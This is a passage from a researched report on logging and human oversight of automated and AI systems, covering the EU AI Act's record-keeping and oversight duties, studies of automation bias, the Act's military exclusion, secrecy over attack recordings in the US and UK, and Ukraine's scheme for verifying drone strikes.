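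The power to stop an automated system may not be enough. The Citigroup trader cancelled the order 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the algorithm began to process it. A weapon system that attacked every 30 seconds would make 28 attacks in that time. If a throttle disabled the system after every two attacks, a person would have to check the results and decide whether to continue before it could attack again. That decision would also leave a record, although an operator could re-enable the system as thoughtlessly as the trader clicked "OK".

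The throttle would have to count attacks across the whole operation. ESMA expects trading firms to apply their limits both to the original order and to the combined total of the smaller orders it is split into, because a faulty algorithm can keep sending small orders that each fall within the limit. Similarly, ten drones limited to two attacks each could make twenty attacks.

Commanders will sometimes have good reason to exceed a limit. The EU's procedure for blocked orders offers a model, because it requires independent verification and a designated person's authorisation for each exception. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders, and by that standard a unit's own commander could not verify the exception. But waiting for someone outside the unit could lead to deaths in combat, so a military might have to allow some exceptions and review them afterwards.

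Trading limits work well because software can measure what they restrict. It can compare an order's value with a maximum, but it has no comparable measure of whether the people beside a launcher are civilians. Limits on the area, time and number of attacks can reduce the harm from a mistake, but they do not make any particular attack lawful. If a weapon system struck a launcher next to a school, the log might show that the system had stayed within every limit. The auditor would then have to find out what the commander knew about the school when choosing the area.

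## Logging and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets general duties for every AI system it classes as high-risk, whereas aviation, road and market regulators each wrote their record-keeping rules for one industry. High-risk systems include software for decisions about jobs, schooling, credit and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. These systems must keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, but with one exception the Act does not expressly require the logs to record what the overseer did.

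These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and a year later for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the Annex III delay mainly to missing technical standards.

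Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Cooley reads this exemption as covering every unit of a model, so a company could keep selling new units of an old design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Until then, a police force could use an older face-recognition system that keeps none of the logs the Act requires.

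### Who owes each duty

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is the deployer.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
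| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and identify any measures the deployer should take |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents |
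| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Providers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, which reproduces the law's text. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same limit for deployers. If an employer's hiring software runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold no logs and would depend on the provider for evidence about its own recruiters.

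Six months is also short next to the five years required of high-frequency traders. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so it should sometimes be longer, but other laws, especially on data protection, can shorten it. The amended Act gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, five years from an infringement to act against the systems it supervises, which include those built into the largest online platforms. A log kept for only the six-month minimum would be deleted a tenth of the way through that time. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but it would have to learn of the problem before the company deleted the log.

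### Traces of the five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers must give overseers these abilities, but can comply even if an overseer never uses them. The table shows what evidence each ability might leave when a recruiter uses hiring software, and whether Article 12 requires the system to log it.

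| Ability | Possible trace | Required by Article 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The recruiter's training results, the alerts they opened, the faults they reported | Faults that could signal a risk, but nothing about the recruiter's understanding |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How often the recruiter agrees with the software, set against how often it is wrong | No |
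| Interpret the output correctly | The score and explanation on screen, the recruiter's written reason | Probably the score, but not the reason |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | The software's ranking beside the recruiter's decision | Not by name, but arguably if overrides point to a risk |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | The time of the command and the state of the system afterwards | Not by name, but probably, because stopping a system often signals a fault |

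The answers are uncertain because of how the logging duty is written. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor its product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. A regulator could argue that overrides are relevant to all three purposes, since a recruiter who keeps reversing the software's scores has probably found something wrong with it.

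A provider could reply that the article is meant to ensure the traceability of the system's "functioning", which does not include a recruiter's decision. The article also expressly requires the names of human reviewers for one type of system, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend to require such details for every system. A provider could therefore plausibly defend a log that mentions no human.

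Even on a broad reading, Article 12 would leave some oversight unrecorded. The duty covers events that the AI system can log automatically, but a recruiter might override a low score by phoning the applicant and arranging an interview in a separate calendar. Another recruiter might distrust the software and not open it. Neither decision would appear in the log, so careful supervision would look the same as no supervision.

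It is hard to check how a person interpreted a system's output without a record of the display, as in the Citigroup case. A recruiter might take a score of 80 to mean an 80 per cent chance of success in the job when it only means that the applicant ranked above 80 per cent of the others. If the log kept the score but not the label beside it, an auditor could not tell from the log why the recruiter made the mistake.

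Resistance to automation bias can't be recorded directly, and Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency. A recruiter could pass a test on automation bias and still accept every score the system produces. The best evidence would come from deliberate tests like those at airports, which project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. An employer could similarly mix in applications with scores known to be wrong and record how many the recruiter caught. The Act doesn't require such tests. Running them on a weapons console would require an absolutely reliable block on firing, so a military would probably use a simulator, where operators know that nothing real is at stake.

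### Naming the people who confirm a match

The Act expressly requires logs of human oversight only for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The log must identify the people involved in that check.

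Suppose a stadium's system identifies a visitor as someone on its list of banned fans, and two reviewers check the match. The four log entries that Article 12 requires as a minimum would establish these facts.

| Minimum entry | What it proves | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of use: 12:00 to 18:00 | The system was running | When it found the match and how long each reviewer looked |
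| Database: the list of banned fans | Which list the system searched | Which photograph the reviewers compared, and how old it was |
| The visitor's image | What the system matched | How confident the software was |
| Reviewers: A and B | Who took part in the check | Whether each confirmed or rejected the match, and whether B saw A's answer first |

The most serious omission is that the list requires the reviewers' identities but not their decisions, so an auditor could not use the minimum entries to calculate how often they rejected a match. The entries also cover only images that led to a match, so they give no evidence about banned fans whom the system missed. Providers may log more than the minimum, and it would be sensible for them to do so.

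The order of the answers matters because the second check is much more useful if it is independent. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only about four. If B follows A, all 20 will get through. The minimum log would look the same in both cases. A system could prevent some of this copying by hiding A's answer until B has entered one, and log that it had done so.

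Recording who reviewed a face recognition match does not show whether the match was correct, as police trials of live face recognition in London illustrated well before the Act. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and reported in 2019 on 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 and judged 26 credible, so they were clearly not approving every match. Officers then stopped 22 people, and identity checks showed that 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist.

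The rule does not require two reviewers for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use such systems, and their mistakes can lead to arrest or deportation. The log must name the people who verify results "as referred to in Article 14(5)", but a police force exempt from the two-person check could argue that it has no such people to name. The better reading is that anyone who verifies a match must still appear in the log, because the exception removes only the need for a separate check by two people.

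Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect have further duties under Article 26. They need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts. They must document every use in the case file, show the file to regulators on request, and submit annual reports, but they can withhold sensitive operational data.

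These records let someone outside the team running the search make a decision about it, which the reviewers' names cannot do. If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Deletion protects the person they searched for, but it may also destroy evidence of what the police did before the refusal.

### Experiments on human overseers

Oversight can fail even when people have the time and information they need. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, from 82 per cent to 46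 per cent.

David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of possible matches from a face recognition system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. An auditor should therefore want to know what training the two reviewers in a biometric log had, as well as their names and job titles.

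Adding a second person may also help less than expected. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice from automation and to miss problems it failed to report. The crews worked together, whereas the Act requires two people to verify a match separately, so the result applies more to shared checks than to the Act's rule.

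In the same experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the automation had missed. Such training might stop a weapons operator from approving the wrong van without helping them spot a child the software had not marked.

Some evidence is less discouraging. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. People may defer to advice in general. If so, replacing the software with a human adviser would not remove the problem.

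The experiment closest to the Act's purpose came from the Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025. The Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions using AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The decisions were simulated, and professionals might take more care when a real applicant could sue. But real overseers also face deadlines, long queues and rarer errors, which might make them less careful.

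### Standards and guidance

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The people who write the standards can therefore decide in practice whether a log has to mention the overseer.

CEN, the European standards body, sent its draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June but was not finished. The Commission has also asked for a standard on human oversight. An earlier plan combined oversight with logging and transparency, but the May draft covers only logging.

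The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system functioned, so that an authority can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Its examples of events are changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing resources, security and data quality. None is a human decision, although the draft has a separate clause on the people who review biometric matches.

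Two details in the draft could still help an auditor. It counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a system could log that an alarm sounded and nobody responded. If the harm from a hazard would be irreversible, the draft also calls for keeping logs until someone can identify and attribute that harm. A killing is irreversible, and relatives may take months to learn which strike caused it, so for a weapon this rule would be much better than a fixed six-month period.

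The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the logging and oversight rules, and now also on the deployer's duties in Article 26, but sets no deadline. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the provider's duties, possibly including logging and oversight.

### Better logs or better paperwork

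Some researchers think the solution is to specify what the log must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, software versions and errors does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It proposes that systems also record when authority passes between person and machine, when someone checks the output, any attempts to correct misunderstandings, and who owns the final decision. It applies this scheme to an invented hiring process and to a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares.

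Such a log would be far more useful than the minimum. If it showed that nobody had opened an applicant's file before the rejection, it would prove that the recruiter had not reviewed the file in the system. But the two cases illustrate the scheme without testing whether auditors could use it to tell careful from careless oversight. The paper's claim that Article 12 already requires these records is doubtful, because the article contains so little about people.

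The opposite worry is that companies will produce evidence of oversight without improving the oversight itself. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart proves human oversight. It recommends instead a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the circumstances in which they must intervene, a route for escalation, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A company can write all of this before the system makes its first decision, except the record of abnormal behaviour, which has to come from actual use.

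Ben Green took the criticism further in 2022, after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. If he is right, a more detailed log could do harm, because a longer record of human approvals could make a bad system seem legitimate.

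Detailed logs are still useful, mainly because they can disprove a claim of oversight. They can show that a reviewer had no access to the evidence, approved cases faster than anyone could read them, or never rejected any. To support a claim that oversight worked, an auditor also needs independent checks of the outcomes, such as the identity checks in London. Article 12 does not require anyone to log those results.

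### Military and dual-use systems

None of these duties applies to a weapon. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a copy of the provision on scope, shows that the Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The 2026 amendment left this exclusion in place.

The Act excludes military AI because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the EU treaties cover defence policy separately and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in "the use of lethal force". However, international law has no equivalent of Article 12's requirement for automatic logs.

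The preamble also deals with systems that have both military and civilian uses.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells targeting software only to armies | No |
| A company sells image-recognition software to armies and police | Yes, to the provider and the police, but not to the armies' military use |
| Police borrow an army's surveillance software for a search | Yes, even if the use is temporary |
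| An army uses a face-recognition system built for civilians | Not to the military use |

Experts quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* disagree about how clearly the Act covers dual-use systems. Lingevičius objects that it does not explicitly address them. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify notes that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. Both have a point, because the binding article addresses dual use only through the word "exclusively", while the details are in the preamble, which guides courts but does not create duties by itself. Verfassungsblog adds that it is hard to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. An agency that monitors a border for both smugglers and foreign agents could have a reason to describe its system as a national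 security tool.

Armies could still acquire logging tools through the rule on dual-use products. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to police and armies, it must build in automatic logging for the police, and the army's copy may include it too. But the Act would not require the army to switch the logging on, keep the logs or assign a competent overseer. The company could also sell the army a separate version without logging.

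If an army copied the biometric rule for the invented engagement, its log would have to record the start and end of the operator's session, the database the software used, the image of the van and the operator's name. It would not have to record that the sensor feed was open for four seconds, or even that the operator approved the target. Requiring a second person would add another name, but the army would still have to decide for itself to record each person's answer before showing it to the other.

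## Secrecy and outside review of attack recordings

Even when a military records an attack perfectly, it can stop outsiders from checking the attack by classifying the recording. Since 2003 a coroner, a news agency, members of Congress and a public inquiry have tried to see records of particular attacks. The force that carried out the attack, or its government, has usually decided how much they saw.

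### The A-10 attack on a British convoy

On 28 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two US A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British patrol near Basra, killing Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull and wounding five other soldiers. The British vehicles carried orange panels to identify them as friendly, but the pilots mistook the panels for rocket launchers.

The US Air Force investigated the attack but did not publish its findings or court-martial anyone. A British Army board of inquiry watched the cockpit video in 2004, according to press reports, but Hull's family received the board's findings without the video.

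Hull's body had returned through an air base in Oxfordshire, so the county's coroner held the inquest. The Ministry of Defence had reportedly denied that the video existed. It then showed the video to the assistant deputy coroner, Andrew Walker, in private, but would not let him play it in court. The United States had classified it as secret, and the ministry argued that international agreements prevented Britain from releasing it on its own. Walker adjourned the inquest on 2 February 2007 until he could show the video in open court. Four days later The Sun, a British newspaper, published a leaked copy, and the US government announced that it would declassify the video.

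The recording let the court hear the pilots make their mistake. They had asked a controller about friendly forces near some Iraqi vehicles to the north, but not about the area to the west, where the British were. One pilot asked for artillery to mark the target. The other attacked without waiting for it or getting the controller's permission, then fired on the same vehicles again. The recording also captured both pilots' distress when they learned whom they had hit, which is strong evidence that the mistake was genuine.

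On 16 March Walker returned a verdict of unlawful killing, saying the attack had no lawful reason and was in that respect criminal. The pilots did not attend, and the inquest's copy of the US investigation report had passages blacked out. An English inquest cannot convict anyone, and no prosecution followed. The leak gave Hull's family an explanation but did not change the outcome for the pilots.

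By the time the United States declassified the video, any enemy could watch it, so the decision does not prove that the video was harmless. The Tarnak Farm case is a better guide. In 2003 the Air Force released cockpit video of that bombing while it was prosecuting the pilots. The A-10 carried different equipment and the war in Iraq was still going on, but a general wish to hide what cockpit cameras can see does not explain why the Air Force released the Tarnak Farm video and withheld the A-10 video for almost four years.

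### The Baghdad helicopter video

On 12 July 2007, two US Apache helicopters fired on a group of men in Baghdad. The attack killed about a dozen people, including Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and driver Saeed Chmagh. The crews also fired on a van that had stopped to pick up the wounded, injuring two children inside.

Two weeks later, US officers showed Reuters editors less than three minutes of the gun-camera video. The excerpt ended before the attack on the van, according to Dean Yates, who ran the agency's Baghdad bureau. Reuters requested the full recording under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records, but did not get it. In April 2010 WikiLeaks published a 39-minute version that the army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning had leaked.

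The part the editors saw was easier to defend, because some of the men were armed and a crew member mistook a camera for a grenade launcher. In the later part, the crew told the person who authorised the attack on the van that people were collecting bodies and weapons, although the video shows people helping a wounded man. An auditor would particularly want that exchange, to check whether the approval was based on an accurate description.

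Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that such videos showed the war through a soda straw. The recording did leave out nearby fighting involving ground troops. WikiLeaks also published a shorter edit that labelled the journalists' cameras but not the weapons. But the army could have supplied the missing context by releasing more of its own records. It had already cleared the crews and did not reopen the case.

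Leaks are a poor system of review because the leaker and the publisher choose what the public sees, and the leaker may go to prison. A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years for this leak and much larger ones, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

### The boat strike of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. Two people survived the first strike, and a second strike killed them, bringing the death toll to 11. President Trump published a short clip the same day, which showed the first strike but not the second.

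In December Admiral Frank Bradley, who had commanded the operation, showed lawmakers the video in private and told them that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not given a "kill them all" order. According to This Was News' *News on December 05, 2025* (2025), a digest of an Associated Press report, Representative Adam Smith called the video deeply troubling and described US forces killing two people in distress. Senator Tom Cotton defended the operation. Lawmakers demanded the full video and the written orders, which the administration had largely refused to release. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for records of the strike.

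Hegseth later said the Pentagon would not publish the full video, which he called top secret, but that the armed services committees could see it. Congress then withheld a quarter of his travel budget until the committees received unedited video of the strikes.

Publishing the images would probably not have ended the argument over whether the attack was justified, because people who had watched them disagreed. But it would have let others judge whether the two survivors were clinging to wreckage or trying to continue the voyage, which matters because the law of war protects shipwrecked people who do not fight on.

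The Pentagon has continued to publish video of other attacks. In August 2026 it released footage of a strike that killed two people, according to KYMA's *Released video shows military strike on a suspected drug trafficking boat* (2026). By November the campaign had killed at least 240 people. Hegseth, facing calls for impeachment, described the campaign as lawful and successful (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*).

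### Missing data at Britain's Afghanistan inquiry

In Britain, investigators also had to find out which records still existed. A public inquiry led by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave is examining allegations that special forces executed people during raids in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013, and that others covered up the killings. Military police had earlier examined 675 allegations about British operations there, including some of detainee abuse. They closed that investigation in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*.

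The police had wanted to copy a special forces server that the inquiry calls ITS1. Special forces blocked them, and in 2016 a contractor ran a program designed to permanently erase files that users had already deleted, the BBC reported. The inquiry heard that the deletion was "direct disobeyance" of the police's demand to preserve all the data, according to The Independent. It also heard that the police had been told not to act on the deletion, according to Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action' over special forces data*.

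The ministry told the inquiry that there were no back-up drives. The inquiry learned of them only because someone came forward in December 2023 and said where to find them. It then seized drives from special forces sites that held terabytes of data. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair's update* (2025) describes how its team made a master copy and a working copy of one drive, so that examining the data could not damage the original. The team also had to find suitable computers and people with security clearance. The inquiry may be able to recover the record from the back-ups, but special forces had held those too.

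*Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (Overton, 2026) reports that investigators have also found 10,000 photographs from the raids, and that most of the SAS personnel they approached have refused to answer questions. Specialists are comparing surviving photographs with special forces' written accounts of the raids, according to the *Inquiry update newsletter March 2026* (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, 2026). A photograph can contradict a claim about where someone died. It is less useful for testing the allegation that soldiers planted weapons, because a picture of a rifle beside a body does not show who put it there.

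In September 2026 the ministry revealed a further 97 million documents and thought about 1,200 of them might be relevant. Haddon-Cave said the "somewhat casual way" it had told the inquiry about them did not inspire confidence (Barker, *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*, 2026). Two months later the inquiry heard that an earlier review team had not seen key evidence (BRFM, *Team reviewing alleged war crimes did not see key evidence*, 2026).

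An outside reviewer therefore needs a list of the military's recordings that was made before anyone knew which attacks would cause trouble. The list could give each file's number, date and hash, which would let the reviewer detect a missing or altered file without seeing its contents.

### What an enemy could learn

Some of this secrecy protects lives. Video from an aircraft can show an enemy how much detail its cameras pick up, from how far away and in what light. Rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, can reveal where to shelter from attack. An enemy who knows the target signatures, the features software uses to recognise a tank or a launcher, knows what to cover up. Knowing the software's limits also helps an enemy choose when to move. For example, an enemy who learned that Maven's early versions did badly in snow could have waited for a snowstorm.

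Auditors most need the software's decision rules, and these are often the most dangerous part of the record to reveal. Suppose the software in the invented engagement proposes any vehicle that scores at least 0.80, and the van scored 0.81. An auditor who has both numbers can see that the van barely qualified and ask whether the screen made this clear to the operator. If the unit had lowered the threshold from 0.90 the night before, the auditor would learn that someone other than the operator had helped cause the attack.

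An enemy who knew the threshold and the features behind the score could try disguises until its vehicles scored 0.79. That knowledge would stay useful for as long as the army used the software, perhaps for years, whereas the van's position would be out of date within the hour.

| Part of the record | What an auditor could learn | What an enemy could learn | What a military could release |
|---|---|---|---|
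| Approval time and warnings | How long the operator had and what they knew | Little from one attack, but the unit's usual reaction time from many | The times, after a delay |
| Sensor video | What the operator could see | The range and detail of the camera | A blurred or cropped copy |
| Rules of engagement | Whether the attack was allowed | How to avoid attack | A summary of the rule that applied |
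| Score, threshold and features | Why the software proposed the van | How to disguise a vehicle | The finding of a reviewer with clearance |

A state may also hide a recording because it shows a blunder or a crime. Officials can cite national security whatever their motive, but outsiders can check that claim against what the state has already published. The Pentagon's clips of boat strikes make it harder to argue that every image from those cameras would expose a secret. The full video of the 2 September strike might still show how long US forces can watch a boat, or include technical data that the clips left out. But the Pentagon could cut or blur those details and still show what happened to the survivors.

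Officials also classify material by mistake or out of habit. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 memo in which the deputy defense secretary blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications. The Air Force acknowledged high error rates and frequent over-classification in a notice. The Pentagon plans to try AI tools for classification within six months. These tools may apply the rules more consistently, but they will still hide too much if the rules are overcautious.

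### Legal grounds for refusal

President Obama's 2009 order on classification set three levels, according to whether disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. It forbade officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. This rule is weak because the official who applies it usually works for the organisation that would be embarrassed.

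The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records and records protected by certain other laws, including the one on military flight data files. A requester can sue, and a judge can read the withheld record in private, but judges usually defer to the government's prediction that releasing it would cause harm. An agency can also refuse to confirm that a record exists, which leaves the requester little basis for a challenge.

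The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit entirely. If neither side can argue its case without the secret evidence, the judge may dismiss the suit. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report.

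The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court, but in 2005 an appeals court found no fraud by the Air Force, which could have been worried about revealing how the bomber itself worked. Even if that was the motive, a judge who had read the report in 1953 could have released the findings on maintenance and held back the rest.

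British ministers can also ask a court to exclude secret evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* explains that the Justice and Security Act 2013 gave them another option in civil cases, the closed material procedure, for material whose disclosure would damage national security. The judge can read the evidence and rely on it, but the other side cannot see it. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the excluded side but normally cannot discuss the evidence with them after reading it. For an auditor this is better than the American privilege, because at least one independent person examines the record. But it is harder on a bereaved family, because they could lose their case without learning why.

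Britain's freedom-of-information law gives special forces stronger protection than the rest of the military. It exempts information that comes from them or relates to them, however great the public interest in releasing it.

The Afghanistan inquiry has gone further than most by excluding the military from some of its hearings. Some witnesses would testify only if nobody connected with the armed forces was present, so the inquiry held "Green hearings" with a small group of people who had clearance. A former senior officer challenged the arrangement as unfair. In August 2026 the High Court refused to give the officer's side more of the sensitive material and rejected a confidentiality ring, which would have let a few named people read the material but not share it, according to Solicitor News' *High Court rejects further Green Hearings disclosure* (2026).

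The law also limits how long an inquiry can keep evidence from the ministry. According to the *Open Ruling on the Approach in Principle to Restricted Closed Hearings* from the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, the evidence and responsibility for the secrecy orders pass to the defence secretary when the inquiry ends. The ministry proposed that a few senior civilians, rather than military personnel, hold the Green material. That would reassure some witnesses, but a law on weapons audits could avoid the problem by naming a custodian outside the defence ministry.

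### Decisions hidden twice

Even someone with clearance to read the whole record may be unable to explain why an AI system chose a target. Government secrecy keeps the public from seeing how officials use AI, and the software is so complex that the officials themselves can't see how it reaches its results. The law professor Ashley Deeks named her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) after this combination, and DiNapoli cites the book on how to govern opaque algorithms inside secretive institutions.

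Secrecy makes the opacity worse. Outside researchers find many faults in commercial AI by testing it, but they cannot test a classified targeting system. A congressional committee that asks about the system may be told that it passed its tests, and have nobody on staff who can question the answer. The lawmakers who watched the boat strike could at least judge the images for themselves, but if they had been shown a score of 0.81, they would have needed an engineer to explain it.

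Deeks looks for remedies mainly among people who already have access to secrets. She proposes that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI in national security through a law modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and notify Congress. She also wants government lawyers involved while engineers are still designing a system, and overseers to have more technical expertise. Allies and technology companies can add some pressure, because they know about some systems that the public does not.

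A covert-action model suits rare and important decisions, such as whether to deploy a new targeting system or let it attack without approval for each target. The model could not cover each of 1,000 targets a day. The boat strike also shows that members of Congress can see the evidence and still split largely along party lines. Her proposals would still be a clear improvement on leaving a committee to learn about a system from the press.

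The software's opacity also needs a technical remedy. If the military kept the exact version of the software and the images it had processed, a reviewer could rerun the software on the images of the van, then remove the roof rack from them or change the lighting and see whether the score fell below the threshold. This would not fully explain how the software works, but it could show that the van became a target because of its roof rack.

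### Why civilian records are confidential

Civilian bodies keep records confidential mainly to protect the people in them or the companies that own them. Confidentiality rules limit who can publish a record or use it against someone, but they rarely keep it from investigators. For example, the NTSB can listen to cockpit recordings that it is not allowed to release.

Trading software is the closest comparison to targeting software. A rival who knew a firm's strategy and limits could trade against it, so firms keep both secret. Regulators can still demand this information, and the regulators' staff must keep it confidential. The need for secrecy affects who inspects the firm and what they may publish, but does not exempt the firm from inspection.

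A leak from a weapons inspector could cause deaths as well as financial losses, so a military has good reason to insist on vetting. But the government could refuse clearance to anyone likely to be critical. A judge or a parliamentary body could choose the inspectors instead, and the government could object on security grounds but would have to explain them.

### Partial openness

Delaying release can protect information that goes out of date. A unit's position may be safe to reveal within days, while a camera or a piece of software may stay in service for decades. A single waiting period for the whole record would be too long for some parts and too short for others. Hull's family waited almost four years to see the video, and Reuters nearly three, but neither wait followed a timetable, and each ended only because of a leak. If each type of data had a fixed release date, the military would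 have to justify any longer wait. Even then, witnesses forget and relatives die before the release.

Redaction can allow earlier release, but that depends on who decides what to redact. In January 2025 Britain's defence ministry asked the Afghanistan inquiry to pause all publication until the inquiry had heard the evidence on the raids, and argued for a blanket approach to redacting testimony. The chair rejected both requests and decided to consider redactions case by case. This takes longer, but someone outside the ministry has to agree that a passage is dangerous before it is redacted.

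Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that an adversary can work out sensitive information from scattered pieces of declassified data. The time of one approval reveals little about a unit, but the times and places of a thousand approvals could show how quickly it reacts and where its drones patrol. Whoever decides what to release therefore has to consider the releases together.

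Reviewers with clearance avoid most of this danger because they can read everything and publish only their conclusions. In the invented engagement, they could report that the operator had the feed open for four seconds and that the van had barely met the software's criteria, without revealing the threshold. The public would have to trust them, so they should be able to say when a military refused them access.

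Total figures are the easiest for governments to publish, but outsiders cannot easily check them. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), the Pentagon's civilian casualty report of August 2026 counted no civilians killed in boat strikes. Government officials called the report "sickening" and a "joke". The administration says the people on the boats worked for drug cartels with which it is at war, so the count of zero depends on whom it considers a civilian, which a more exact total would not settle.

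A more useful figure would be the share of attacks in which the operator approved a target without opening the sensor feed. It would reveal little about cameras or target signatures. But a unit that chose which attacks to count could leave out the worst ones, so a reviewer with access to the full list of recordings would have to choose the sample.

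## Recording in combat

Even a reviewer with every clearance needs a record to review, and civil record-keeping relies on conditions that are easy to take for granted in peacetime. Investigators can usually recover the recording device or receive its data over a working link. They can trust its clock, they learn how each trip ended, and they can compare that trip with others made in similar conditions. Although drivers and companies sometimes cheat, no enemy is trying to jam, deceive or capture the equipment.

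The war in Ukraine strains all six conditions, yet Ukrainian forces film their attacks on an enormous scale.

### Points for verified strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, rewards military units for strikes they can prove. Troops upload video of an attack to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield management software. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, then check the video, according to Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026). Units spend their points on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online market. They ordered $1 billion worth in the market's first year, according to Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

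Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The second is needed because the attack drone's video normally ends at impact, before the result is visible. In one case from April 2026, the attack drone's camera filmed a Russian soldier until the picture cut out, and a surveillance drone then filmed the body.

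The analysts, in an office block in Kyiv, review thousands of hits a day and grade each one as "hit" or "destroyed", according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. When the BBC visited, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20.

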